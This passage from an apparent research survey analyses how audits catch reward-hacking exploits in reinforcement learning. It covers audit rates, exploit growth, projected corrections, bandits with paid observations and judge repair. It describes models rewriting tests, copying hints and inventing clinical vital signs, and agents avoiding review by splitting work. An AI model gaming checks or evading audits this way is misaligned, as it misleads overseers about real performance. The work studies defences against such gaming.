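In the second case, an exploit that starts at 0.01% reaches 90% in only 23 steps, and the engineers do about six audits in that time. Most of those audits happen in the early steps, when the exploit is still very rare.

The audit rates in the two cases differ by a factor of 10, but the exponents differ by a factor of 195, because the first case also has about four times as many episodes per step and a fifth of the growth. The audit rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether an exploit will be caught early. At the same 1% rate, with 100 episodes per step and $\Delta=0.5$, the exponent is only 2, and an exploit has a 90% chance of passing 5% unnoticed. Halving the learning rate roughly halves $\Delta$ and doubles the exponent, which would cut the 31% in the table to 9%, but it also slows the learning of everything else.

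Engineers can solve the formula for the number of audits per step that gives a 95% chance of catching an exploit before it reaches a given share.

| Share to stay below | $\Delta=0.02$ | $\Delta=0.1$ | $\Delta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.0 | 30 | 149 |
| 5% | 1.2 | 5.8 | 29 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.43 | 2.2 |

Epidemiologists use the same calculation to decide how many virus samples to sequence. Wohl, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sample size calculations for pathogen variant surveillance*, consider a variant that starts at one infection in 10,000 and whose log-odds grow by 0.1 a day. They find that 196 sequences a week give a 95% chance of detecting it before it passes 1% of infections. The formula above gives 211 because, unlike them, it does not round the time available up to a whole day.

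Plant-disease researchers reached a similar rule earlier. Parnell, Gottwald and colleagues, in *Early detection surveillance for an emerging plant pathogen*, tested a rule of thumb that predicts how common a disease will be at its first discovery from the sampling effort and the speed of the epidemic. Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance*, added imperfect tests and a lag before an infection becomes detectable. For audits that recognise the exploit with probability $s$ and take $L$ steps to return a verdict, their result gives an average share at first detection of about

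$$\frac{\Delta\,e^{\Delta L}}{s\,Np},$$

as long as the share is still small. Reviewers who miss half of the exploits double it. In the first case above, a delay of 20 steps multiplies it by 7.4, from 1% to about 7%.

Whether a faster review is worth its extra cost therefore depends on how quickly the exploit spreads. Mastin and colleagues compared two ways of detecting a disease of rhododendrons: visual inspection, at £10 per shrub, and a field test, at £16, that detects infections 11 days earlier. Because the disease spreads by only about 0.3% a day, earlier detection helped little. The test also missed more infections, and it cost 1.9 times as much to achieve the same protection. It would have become the cheaper method at a growth rate of about 6% a day.

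### How constant the growth is

A fixed $\Delta$ matches the replicator equation, an idealised learning rule in which the log-odds between two behaviours change at a rate equal to the difference in their rewards. Biologists use this equation to model competing types in a population. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) connects it to the natural policy gradient, a variant of the policy gradient that measures a step by how much it changes the agent's probabilities instead of its parameters.

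*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that under plain gradient steps, when each behaviour has its own parameter, that parameter moves in proportion to the behaviour's current probability, so rare behaviour grows very slowly at first. If an agent has a single parameter for the log-odds of cheating, the log-odds grow by $\Delta q(1-q)$ per step. An exploit that rises from 0.1% to 5% then appears in about 80 times as many episodes as it would under constant growth, so audits have proportionally more chances to catch it. A language model lies between these two cases, because its behaviours share parameters and training on one can make another more likely.

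Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, simulate a richer model of this kind. For every prompt, they track the probabilities of a correct response, an exploit and anything else, and each batch of rewards shifts the log-odds, including those on other prompts. They fitted the simulator to ten training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict when exploits would make up half of a larger model's responses. Its predictions of the typical step were off by 11.3% on average. But repeated runs with identical settings reached half at different times, and a higher initial rate of exploits did not always make this happen sooner. Sampling more responses per prompt could make it happen sooner, because an early discovery becomes more likely. A larger $N$ can therefore speed up the spread of the exploit as well as add audits.

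### What the first catch achieves

If every reward moves the parameters in proportion to its size, the score of −99 for the first exploit caught at a 1% audit rate cancels, on average, the rewards from the uncaught exploits before it. But in 37% of runs, more than 99 uncaught exploits come first, and the penalty is too small to cancel their effect.

The outcome is more lopsided under constant growth, where the log-odds rise by the same $\Delta$ whether exploits are rare or common. Each exploit must then raise them by $\Delta/(Nq)$, so a catch at share $q$ lowers them by $\Delta/(Npq)$, and early catches have a much larger effect than late ones. In the first case in the table, with an exploit that starts at 0.01%, the growth in log-odds before the first catch and the reduction from that catch both average 4.0 across runs. In the median run, though, the log-odds have risen by 4.3 when the engineers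 catch the exploit at 0.7%, and the catch lowers them by only 1.4. The share falls to 0.17%, still 17 times its starting value. The first catch fully reverses the growth in about a quarter of runs.

Real updates usually achieve less than this calculation suggests. Gradient clipping, Adam and division by the group's standard deviation all shrink a large penalty. Trainers may also leave out the weight and replace the test result with the engineer's verdict, which does not undo the reinforcement that earlier exploits received. If all the passing responses in a group are exploits and the engineers catch every one, exploits and failures score the same, so the group contributes no update, while exploits in unaudited groups are still reinforced. In a coding run where Li and colleagues used unweighted verdicts on eight groups per step, exploits still made up 46% of responses late in training. When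 they chose groups the same way but scored each caught exploit below an ordinary failure, the figure was 0.04%.

Catching an exploit for the first time helps far more if someone acts on it. An engineer who repairs the tests, or writes an automatic check for the exploit, changes the reward of every later episode, whereas a single penalty changes one update. The agent may still find another version of the exploit. The coding models in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) could rewrite their own tests. They often did so for about the first ten steps, but their solutions failed even the rewritten tests. They then turned to honest attempts, and from about step 25 they went back to rewriting tests in a way that worked. Failure, rather than an audit, discouraged the first version, but a penalty for one version would likewise leave the models able to try another.

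### Exploits that audits never reach

A policy gradient learns only from episodes that the agent has produced. If an exploit has a probability of one in a billion per episode, a run of a million episodes has a 0.1% chance of containing it. Without an example, the tests can't reinforce the exploit directly and the audits can't discourage it. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* concludes that if the rate is many orders of magnitude below one per run, the run is very unlikely to produce a model that cheats. However, such rates are hard to estimate because many different texts can carry out the same exploit. And if the exploit never appears in training, the tendency towards it remains, and the agent may later meet situations that make the exploit far more likely.

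Penalties for other exploits might still indirectly suppress one that audits have not caught. The available evidence concerns the opposite effect, in which learning some exploits leads a model to use others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. GPT-OSS models that had learned some of the exploits readily used others that were absent from their training. Qwen models did so only when the prompt explicitly asked them to cheat. The experiments did not measure whether penalties carry over just as unevenly. If they do, penalizing one exploit may not suppress another.

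Auditors can't recognise some exploits even when they occur in audited episodes. The effective audit rate for these exploits is zero, so the formula puts no limit on how far they spread. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that when training penalised only the detectable exploits, the models ended up with a high rate of undetectable ones.

### When honest behaviour has nearly vanished

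An exploit can also spread so far that almost no honest successes remain. Suppose 0.1% of episodes are honest successes and the rest are exploits. Nearly every audit then catches an exploit, but only 0.8% of groups of eight contain an honest success to reinforce. In the other groups, a full audit gives every response a reward of 0, so every advantage is zero.

A formula in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) shows how little each exploit then teaches. After one episode with advantage $A$, the logits (the numbers that a softmax turns into probabilities) move by a distance

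$$\eta\,|A|\,\sqrt{1-2P_c+\textstyle\sum_j P_j^2},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $P_c$ the probability of the behaviour that occurred, and the sum runs over all behaviours. With only two behaviours, the square root equals $\sqrt2\,(1-P_c)$. For the same advantage, an honest success therefore moves the logits about a thousand times as far as an exploit, but it occurs once in a thousand episodes. With plain gradient steps and an audit of every episode, an agent that is 0.1% honest needs about 76 times as many steps to become half honest as one that starts at 10%. Going back to a version saved before the exploit took over will usually be cheaper.

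### What drives the growth

The calculations so far take $\Delta$ as given. Moya and colleagues derive the growth rate from the policy gradient itself, for training on test results by exact and infinitely small steps. They sort responses into correct ones ($C$), exploits ($E$) and failures ($F$), and assume that the tests accept every correct response. Let $P$ be the probability of passing the tests and $h$ the fraction of passing responses that are exploits, so that $q=Ph$. For each group, let $\bar s$ be the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the group more likely. Then

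$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{h}{1-h}=P(1-P)\Big[(\bar s_E-\bar s_C)\cdot(\bar s_C-\bar s_F)+h\,\lVert\bar s_E-\bar s_C\rVert^2\Big].$$

The second term, *hack bias*, arises because exploits contribute to the test-reward gradient in proportion to their share of the passes. It is never negative, and it grows as exploits spread if the directions stay the same. The first term, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, measures whether the direction that favours correct responses over failures also favours exploits over correct responses. For example, a coding agent that learns to pay close attention to the test file may get better at solving the task but improve even more at exploiting the tests. When leakage is negative, exploits gain on correct responses only once $h$ exceeds a threshold.

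A rare exploit therefore doesn't automatically become more common relative to correct responses. In their simplest example, each group has its own logit, and the right-hand side reduces to $(1-P)(P_E-P_C)$, where $P_E$ and $P_C$ are the probabilities of an exploit and of a correct response. If the agent solves 30% of tasks honestly and cheats on 1%, exploits become a smaller fraction of the passes. Their share of all episodes still rises at first, because exploits and correct responses both replace failures. On tasks that the agent can't solve honestly, any exploits already outnumber correct responses.

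A rising $h$ doesn't by itself mean that the agent is getting worse. The probability of a correct response is $P(1-h)$, which falls only when

$$P\,\frac{dh}{dt}>(1-h)\,\frac{dP}{dt},$$

that is, when the shift towards exploits costs more correct responses than the rising pass rate adds. This is the condition for test scores to go up while true performance goes down.

### What the test results cannot reveal

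The proof described in the first section shows that a monitor with access only to the training record can't determine whether exploits exist. Moya and colleagues extend it by taking any labelling of the passing responses as correct or exploit and exchanging the two labels everywhere. The tests return the same results under both labellings, so two training runs with the same random choices are identical at every step.

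A monitor must then give the same verdict on a particular passing response under both labellings, so it is wrong under one of them. If its verdict is random, its error probabilities under the two labellings add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. Knowing that exploits exist doesn't help, because they exist under both labellings.

The same swap means that no rule relying on the record alone can guarantee an update that makes exploits rarer without also making correct responses rarer. Any update that achieves this under one labelling makes correct responses rarer under the other.

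This limit applies to common safeguards such as a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty restricts how much the probability of exploits can change, but not in which direction. For example, if the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) of the new policy from the old one is 0.02, that probability can rise or fall by at most 10 percentage points. Like the proof about detection, these are worst-case results.

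### The projected audit correction

The obvious way to use audits is to subtract from each update a multiple $\lambda$ of $\nabla P_E$, the direction that makes exploits more likely. But correct responses and exploits share parameters, so this can make both rarer. Moya and colleagues therefore first remove the part of $\nabla P_E$ that lies along the test-reward gradient $g$:

$$u=-\lambda\left(\nabla P_E-\frac{g\cdot\nabla P_E}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right),\qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt}=g+u.$$

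Since $u$ is perpendicular to $g$, the correction does not change how fast the pass rate rises at that moment. Any probability the correction takes from exploits therefore goes to correct responses.

Their guarantee rests on three assumptions. The probabilities must change smoothly, with both correct responses and exploits still possible. The audits must cover every exploit that the agent produces. And the correction must stay strong enough: if $S$ is the squared length of the bracketed vector, then $S/P\ge\kappa h$ for some fixed $\kappa>0$. Let $b$ be the growth rate of the log-odds that the test reward alone would cause, and $D\ge0$ an upper limit on it. Because $h(1-h)$ is at most ¼,

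$$\frac{dh}{dt}=h(1-h)\,b-\frac{\lambda S}{P}\le\frac D4-\lambda\kappa h,$$

and solving this inequality gives the bound

$$h(t)\le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,h(0)+\frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\left(1-e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\right).$$

The first part fades over time, and the second rises towards a ceiling, which is lower when the correction is stronger. For instance, the ceiling is 5% when $D=0.4$ and $\lambda\kappa=2$.

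The third assumption is hard to satisfy for a rare exploit. Since $\nabla P_E=P_E\,\bar s_E$, the correction term $\lambda S/P$ shrinks in proportion to $h^2$ as the exploit's share $h$ falls, while the growth term shrinks only in proportion to $h$. If $b$ stays positive and $\bar s_E$ doesn't become longer, a rare enough exploit grows despite any correction of fixed strength until the two terms balance, so the correction limits the exploit without removing it.

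Auditing only some exploits, rather than all of them as assumed so far, is enough if the direction estimated from the audited ones agrees well enough with the direction for all exploits. The inverse-probability weights described earlier ensure this agreement on average.

### Tests on bandits and a small language model

Moya and colleagues first tested the theory on *contextual bandits*, environments in which each episode is one response to one prompt. They used eight prompts, each with 48 possible responses split equally among correct responses, exploits and failures, and computed the gradients exactly. Two-thirds of responses passed at the start. When exploits made up 10% of those passes, the pass rate and correctness rose together. When exploits made up at least 30% but less than 50%, correctness rose at first and then fell. At 50% or more, correctness fell throughout.

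The two growth terms explain the difference. At the start of these runs, leakage was −1 and hack bias was $4h$, so exploits gained on correct responses only if $h$ was above 25%. Even with the same tests and the same initial number of exploits, changing only the features the agent sees in failed responses could move this threshold and determine whether correctness declined at all.

When the agent was a small neural network and every exploit was audited, the projected correction reduced exploits and increased correctness from the start. Without the projection, exploits and correctness both fell at first. When the audits covered a fixed subset of the responses, exploits remained common if the subset was small and fell to nearly zero once it was large enough.

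The language-model test used Qwen2-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table of rules. The automatic check covered only the last pair of the answer. Every prompt also contained a hint in which the last pair was right and the rest was wrong, so copying the hint passed the check without solving the task. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on examples of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. Each run then lasted 20 rounds, with eight responses to each of two prompts per round. The figures below are percentages of all responses on test prompts, averaged over five runs for each trained version.

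| Training | Passed the check | Correct | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| Group-relative training, no audits | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| Projected correction, all passes audited | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| Projected correction, half audited | 99.1 | 93.9 | 5.2 |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |
| Unprojected correction, all audited | 99.7 | 98.4 | 1.2 |
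| Unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 96.1 | 3.4 |

After training without audits, the check accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. When a quarter of the passing responses were audited, about 72 per run, 95.2% were correct. A second starting model, trained on a different mixture of examples, showed the same pattern. Its correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5% without audits and rose to 98.1% with a full audit and the projected correction.

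The projection sped up learning. When every pass was audited, correctness on a separate set of prompts after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it. But by the end, the simpler correction did at least as well at every audit rate.

These runs also departed from the theory in a way that helped. The researchers rescaled every correction to the length of the optimizer's step, or to a set minimum if that step was shorter. A batch with one audited exploit therefore moved the model as far as a batch with ten, and the correction did not fade as exploits became rare. But the rescaling also cancels the weight $1/p$, which changes only the correction's length. So the experiment shows that a quarter of the labels gave a good enough direction, but it did not test whether large weights on rare catches work.

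The experiment also did not test whether audits find an exploit in time. Exploits already made up 56% of the passing responses in one starting model and 61% in the other, so a 25% audit rate would catch one or two on average in the first round. If exploits had instead started at 0.1% of responses and stayed there, the same audit rate would have caught an average of 0.08 in a whole run of 320 responses, and 92% of runs would have ended without a catch.

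## Bandits and small environments where rewards are costly or hidden

Moya and colleagues decided in advance what share of responses to audit. A separate line of theory puts a price on every observation and asks how many a learner should buy. Most of its results concern *multi-armed bandits*, in which an agent picks one of $K$ actions, called arms, in each of $T$ rounds and receives a random reward whose average depends on the arm. In the paid version, the agent receives the reward either way but sees it only if it pays a price $c$. (In this section $c$ always means this price, not the cheap reward.)

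### Why paid observations raise the regret

An agent that knew the best arm would always pick it and never pay. The *regret* measures how far a learner falls short of that:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^*-\mu_{A_t}+c\,Q_t\right)\right],$$

where $\mu^*$ is the best arm's average reward, $\mu_{A_t}$ is that of the arm picked in round $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the agent pays to see the reward and 0 otherwise.

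When observing rewards is free, the best regret that an algorithm can guarantee over $T$ rounds grows as $\sqrt T$, but when the agent must pay $c$ each time it sees the reward of the arm it picked, the best guarantee grows as $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) credits Tucker and colleagues (2023) with the proof that no algorithm can do better in general when observations are paid.

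Two arms whose average rewards differ by $\Delta$ are enough to show where the larger power of $T$ comes from. Telling them apart takes about $1/\Delta^2$ observations. If observations are free, the agent loses $\Delta$ each time it plays the worse arm, so it loses about $\Delta\times 1/\Delta^2=1/\Delta$ while finding the better one. An agent that never finds the better arm can lose $\Delta T$ over $T$ rounds. The two losses are equal at the hardest gap, $\Delta=1/\sqrt T$, where each is $\sqrt T$. If the agent is charged $c$ per observation, that charge does not shrink with the gap, so finding the better arm takes about $c/\Delta^2$ in charges. This equals $\Delta T$ at $\Delta=(c/T)^{1/3}$, where each loss is $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

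If observing a reward costs as much as one success earns, the regret over a million rounds is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 when observations are free, ignoring constant factors. The agent buys about 10,000 observations, or one every hundred rounds. At eight times the price, it buys a quarter as many and its regret doubles.

Inverse-probability weighting leads to the same power. If the agent observes each round with probability $p$ and divides what it sees by $p$, it pays $cpT$ in total, and the variance of its estimates grows as $1/p$. With learning rate $\eta$, it loses about $\eta T/p$ to this noise and about $1/\eta$ because it moves away from its initial behaviour slowly. The sum

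$$cpT+\frac{\eta T}{p}+\frac1\eta$$

is smallest, up to a constant, when the three terms are equal. Each is then $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, and the observation rate is $p=c^{-2/3}T^{-1/3}$. A run eight times as long should therefore observe half as large a fraction of its rounds. Tsuchiya and Ito (2024), in *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning*, balance three terms of this kind as learning proceeds. For $K$ arms, when the agent may buy observations of any arm, their regret is at most of order

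$$(cK\log K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}+\sqrt{T\log K}.$$

This bound holds even if an adversary chooses the rewards. When each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution and the best arm leads by a fixed gap, the same algorithm's regret grows only as $\log T$, because the agent soon identifies the best arm with high confidence and almost stops requesting reward observations.

Neither bound transfers directly to rare exploits. A bandit algorithm can pick any arm to learn about it, but engineers can't ask for an exploit that nobody has discovered. A language model also has far too many possible responses to treat each as a separate arm. Baudry and colleagues move towards larger problems by assuming that rewards depend linearly on $d$ observed features of the situation, which gives a regret of order $(cKd)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ up to logarithms.

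### What one more observation is worth

In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, first presented at a 2016 workshop, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study when an agent should observe its reward if each observation carries a penalty. In a bandit, they argue, the best plan is to observe rewards for a while and then stop for good. An agent that skips an observation learns nothing that round and has less time left to use anything it might learn later, so an observation that wasn't worth the penalty in one round is worth even less in the next.

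An agent that judges observations one at a time stops observing too early. Suppose arm A has a known average reward of 0.6, and arm B has succeeded in five of ten observed rounds, so its estimated average is 0.5 under a uniform prior. One more success would raise that estimate only to 0.54, and the agent would still choose A. A rule that looks one observation ahead therefore assigns the observation no value. But B has a 25% chance of being the better arm, and several more observations could reveal this.

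Krueger and colleagues' *mind-changing cost heuristic* estimates how many observations $\hat m$ the agent would need to bring the second-best arm level with the best. The agent pays only if

$$c\,\hat m<\alpha\times(\text{expected regret from committing to the current best arm now}),$$

where $\alpha$ is a setting that controls how readily it pays. In the example, their formula gives $\hat m=3$, and committing to A loses an expected 0.0195 per round. With 1,000 rounds left and $\alpha=1$, the agent pays any price below 6.5. With 100 rounds left, it pays only below 0.65. The same observation is worth ten times as much when the agent has ten times as long to act on it.

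In simulations of 10,000 rounds, with the cost of observing a reward set to 2 and to 50, the heuristic never quite beat the best competing method, but its performance held up better when the cost changed. Two of the competing methods ignored this cost and sometimes did badly as a result.

Krueger and colleagues also tried small environments in which the agent moves between states. One was a corridor that forks at the end. Every route passes through the corridor, so its rewards can't affect any decision, and only the rewards in the two end states are worth observing. Algorithms that estimated the value of each state's reward separately did best there. In a plain chain of ten states, these algorithms made too many observations, and methods that observed every state equally often did better. When the penalty for observing was higher, never observing rewards also did remarkably well in the chain.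 Krueger and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary.

Likewise, an audit is valuable because it could change what the agent does later. Reviewing a step that every bug fix has to include teaches the agent nothing useful, no matter how uncertain that step's reward is.

### Monitored decision processes

A price is only one reason why an agent might not see its reward. A supervisor may have gone home, or a sensor may cover only part of a building. The monitored Markov decision process, mentioned in the first section, covers these cases by giving the agent two systems to deal with at once. The *environment* has states $s^e$ and actions $a^e$ and produces the true reward $r^e$. The *monitor* has its own states $s^m$, actions $a^m$ and reward $r^m$, which is often a charge for observing. At each step the monitor either shows $r^e$ truthfully or returns ⊥, and the agent should maximise

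$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(r^e_{t+1}+r^m_{t+1}\right)\right],$$

where $\gamma<1$ gives later rewards less weight.

In *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a corridor that has a small coin near the agent and a large one at the far end. The agent can see a coin's value only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent takes the nearer coin without pressing the button, never learns its value, and takes it again in every episode.

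Their algorithm separates exploration from maximizing reward. It counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state and regularly sends it to the least-tried pair. The agent learns the route from whether it has arrived, which it can always observe, so hidden rewards can't mislead its exploration. They tested the algorithm on small grid and river environments with several monitors, including a button, a choice of experts and a sequence of penalized steps that unlocked the rewards. Over 100 random seeds, it was the only method that found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every pairing of environment and monitor.

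That algorithm's guarantee holds only if the agent can eventually see every reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where the monitor never shows some rewards. No amount of experience can reveal those rewards to the agent, so the goal is the *minimax-optimal* policy, which is the best policy if every reward that can never be seen takes its lowest possible value.

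Too much pessimism would stop the agent from discovering rewards that are merely hard to see. Their algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In one, the agent assumes the worst about every reward it has not yet seen and otherwise tries to earn as much as possible. In the other, it earns a bonus for actions that might reveal an unseen reward, and the bonus shrinks with each failed attempt. They prove that, with high probability, the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of minimax-optimal in all but about

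$$\frac{|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\,\rho}$$

steps, up to logarithmic factors. Here $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the longest episode, and $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero probability with which the monitor shows a reward. If $\rho$ falls from 100% to 1%, the bound grows a hundredfold. A separate proof for bandits shows that this dependence on $\rho$ is essentially unavoidable.

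In one test, the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time even when switched on, and some cells carried a penalty of −10 that it never showed. The new algorithm learned to avoid those cells and reach the goal, while Parisi and colleagues' earlier algorithm kept entering them. Telling the agent in advance how the monitor worked reduced the steps it needed by 30% on average. On 48 benchmarks from the earlier paper, the new algorithm did better than the earlier one on 43 and about equally well on the other five.

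These methods count visits to every state, so they don't scale to language models as they stand, but their treatment of rewards that nobody can see is still informative. A pessimistic agent, which assumes the worst about rewards it can't observe, would avoid editing any kind of file that reviewers never open. This blocks exploits in those files but also prevents honest fixes that require editing them.

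### Observation by choice and by chance

In most of Parisi and colleagues' tests, the agent can influence which rewards it sees, and the best final policy leaves the monitor off because monitoring carries a penalty of 0.2 per step and hidden rewards still count. Leaving the monitor off is harmless when the agent's objective includes the hidden rewards.

Ordinary training on recorded scores has no such safeguard. Suppose a coding agent can avoid review by splitting its work into small changes. An exploit then scores 1 from the tests if the agent splits its work, and may score 0 if it doesn't. Training therefore reinforces avoiding review along with the exploit, and the audit probability for exploits falls towards zero.

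Random audits remove this incentive, and the agent doesn't have to explore to be observed. Baudry and colleagues assume, as weighted audits require, that given the past and the current situation, the chance of observing a reward doesn't depend on how high or low it is.

Of the monitors Parisi and colleagues tested, the one closest to random audits hides each nonzero reward with probability 50%. It always shows zeros, so the chance of observing a reward still depends on its value. Even with this monitor, the standard exploration methods settled on worse policies. Each method filled in the hidden rewards using a learned reward model that started from random guesses, and those guesses led the agent away from the observations that would have corrected them.

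### Reward predictors trained on few labels

Learned reward models were an early response to Christiano's 2016 problem. In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Finn, Yu and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots that could measure the reward only in some versions of a task. They used the robots' successful behaviour in those versions as demonstrations to infer the reward in the others. This generalised better than fitting a reward predictor directly to the labelled data.

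In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. They fit a reward predictor directly to this feedback, but kept collecting labels as the agents changed. When they used only labels from the start of training, the agents sometimes behaved bizarrely. In the table-tennis game Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies.

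The Pong result follows from using a predictor in place of the reward. Let $f$ be the predicted reward, $r$ the true reward and $s$ the score function. Training on $f$ alone changes the average gradient by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f-r)\,s\right].$$

If each episode is audited with probability $p$, using the true reward on audited episodes and the predictor $f$ on the rest leaves $1-p$ times the bias of using $f$ on every episode. Using $f$ as a control variate removes this bias. Every episode then receives the predicted reward, and audited episodes also receive a correction equal to the true reward minus the prediction, weighted by $1/p$.

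The bias in predicted reward can be negligible at first and grow large during training. For example, a predictor might be exact except on an exploit, which it scores at 0.9 instead of 0. If the exploit appears in one episode per thousand, the average prediction is off by only 0.0009. But if honest attempts succeed 60% of the time, the exploit has a higher predicted reward than an honest attempt, so training makes it more common. Once the agent always uses it, the average predicted reward has risen from about 0.6 to 0.9 and the true reward has fallen to 0.

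Better-chosen labels can reduce such errors. In *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025), Chaudhari, Zhang and colleagues posed the problem of choosing which rewards to label in a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, use the chosen labels to fit a predictor for the rest. Their predictor is deliberately pessimistic, subtracting a multiple $\alpha$ of its own uncertainty $\sigma$ from each estimate. They prove that, with high probability, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

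$$\Gamma+\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\sigma^2]},$$

where $\Gamma$ depends only on the recorded behaviour and the average is over the situations that the best policy $\pi^*$ visits. Labels are therefore most useful where the predictor is uncertain and a good policy would go.

Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so their method, SURE, uses the policy learned so far to estimate where the best one would go. It scores each candidate by the product of $\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$ and a measure of how readily the candidate leads to situations that currently look valuable. They repeated each comparison 50 times in four simulated navigation and locomotion tasks. The table gives results for three of the tasks.

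| Task | Share of states labelled to reach 95% of the full-label return: SURE | Random labels | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 2.25% | 0.32% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.88% | 0.64% |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 0.71% | 7.06% | 2.49% |

Choosing what to label by uncertainty alone worked fairly well for the running robot. In the large maze, it needed nearly 19 times as many labels as SURE because many uncertain places are far from any good route. An adaptation of Chaudhari and colleagues' earlier rule, which favours situations one step before valuable ones, often did little better than random choice.

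These results concern data recorded in advance, in which no new exploit can appear. The pessimism would give unfamiliar behaviour a low score, which is what trainers want. But the proof assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features, so an exploit with the same features as a genuine fix would get the same low uncertainty and high score.

### Envelope sampling

A predictor can also be wrong mainly about outputs that the model rarely produces. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) study this problem for a *judge*, a language model that scores another model's outputs. They examine how to choose a few outputs for experts to label. Trainers use these labels to repair the judge, then train the model against the repaired judge without further labels.

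Its theory treats training as an exact formula. If $\pi(y)$ is the starting model's probability of output $y$, training on a reward $f$ gives

$$\pi_f(y)\propto\pi(y)\,e^{\beta f(y)}.$$

This is the best trade-off between a high reward and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty.

In the paper's model of rare bad outputs, the starting model produces a good output with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and each of $K$ bad ones with probability $\varepsilon/K$. The true reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for a bad one, but the judge gives bad outputs a positive score. With $\varepsilon=1\%$ and a score of +1, the judge is right on 99% of the starting model's outputs. Yet training at $\beta=10$ multiplies the odds of a bad output by $e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$, and 99.6% of the trained model's outputs are bad.

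Suppose each label corrects the judge only on the output the expert labelled. Of the labels on ordinary outputs, 99 in 100 go to the good output, where the judge was already right. The trainers must also find every bad output, because training will concentrate on any they miss. This is the *coupon collector's problem*, in which the last few items take longest to find. Labelling ordinary outputs takes on the order of $(K/\varepsilon)\log K$ labels, while any method of independent sampling needs at least about $K\log K$.

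With 100 bad outputs and the settings above, the paper's theorem implies that after 7,000 labels on ordinary outputs, at least 12 bad outputs remain unlabelled with 95% probability, and the trained model still produces bad outputs at least 96% of the time. Even one unlabelled bad output would account for about 69% of the model's outputs.

The proposed remedy draws outputs for labelling from a different distribution, $\rho$. Let $\tilde r$ be the repaired judge's score. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that training on $\tilde r$ instead of the true reward $r$ loses at most

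$$\frac\beta2\;C(\rho)\;\mathrm{Var}_{\rho}(r-\tilde r),$$

measured by average true reward minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The variance is the repaired judge's remaining error on outputs drawn from $\rho$. The *coverage factor* $C(\rho)$ is the largest ratio, over all outputs and all plausible rewards, of an output's probability after training to its probability under $\rho$. It is very large if training could make some output common that $\rho$ almost never selects.

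The *envelope* is the distribution that minimizes this worst-case ratio. Its probability for each output is proportional to the highest probability that training on any plausible reward could give that output. A reward is plausible if its average and maximum differences from the judge's reward are both within set limits. Trainers usually can't check whether the true reward meets this condition.

To sample from the envelope, they first train a copy of the model on the unrepaired judge. They draw outputs from this copy and keep each one with a probability proportional to

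$$w(s)=\frac{1}{s+(1-s)\,e^{-\beta\sigma(s)}},\qquad \sigma(s)=\min\left\{\frac{M}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}},\,S\right\},$$

where $s$ is the copy's probability of that output, and $M$ and $S$ are the two limits on how far a plausible reward can differ from the judge's. The weight falls as $s$ rises, so the procedure favours outputs that are rare even in the copy. In the model of rare bad outputs, the envelope needs on the order of $K\log K$ labels. For the example with 100 bad outputs, 1,536 labels find all of them with at least 95% probability.

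In the first experiment, a small language model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. The judge scored how completely each note filled nine standard sections, which rewarded notes that listed vital signs. In one transcript, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked completely normal. The note listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other invented readings, and the judge gave it full marks.

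GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the true rewards in place of a physician. It labelled eight notes, and another model rewrote the judge's instructions to fix any errors the labels revealed. The table compares the results after 128 training updates, averaged over three runs.

| Source of the eight labelled notes | Quality (0 to 1) | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Original judge's score |
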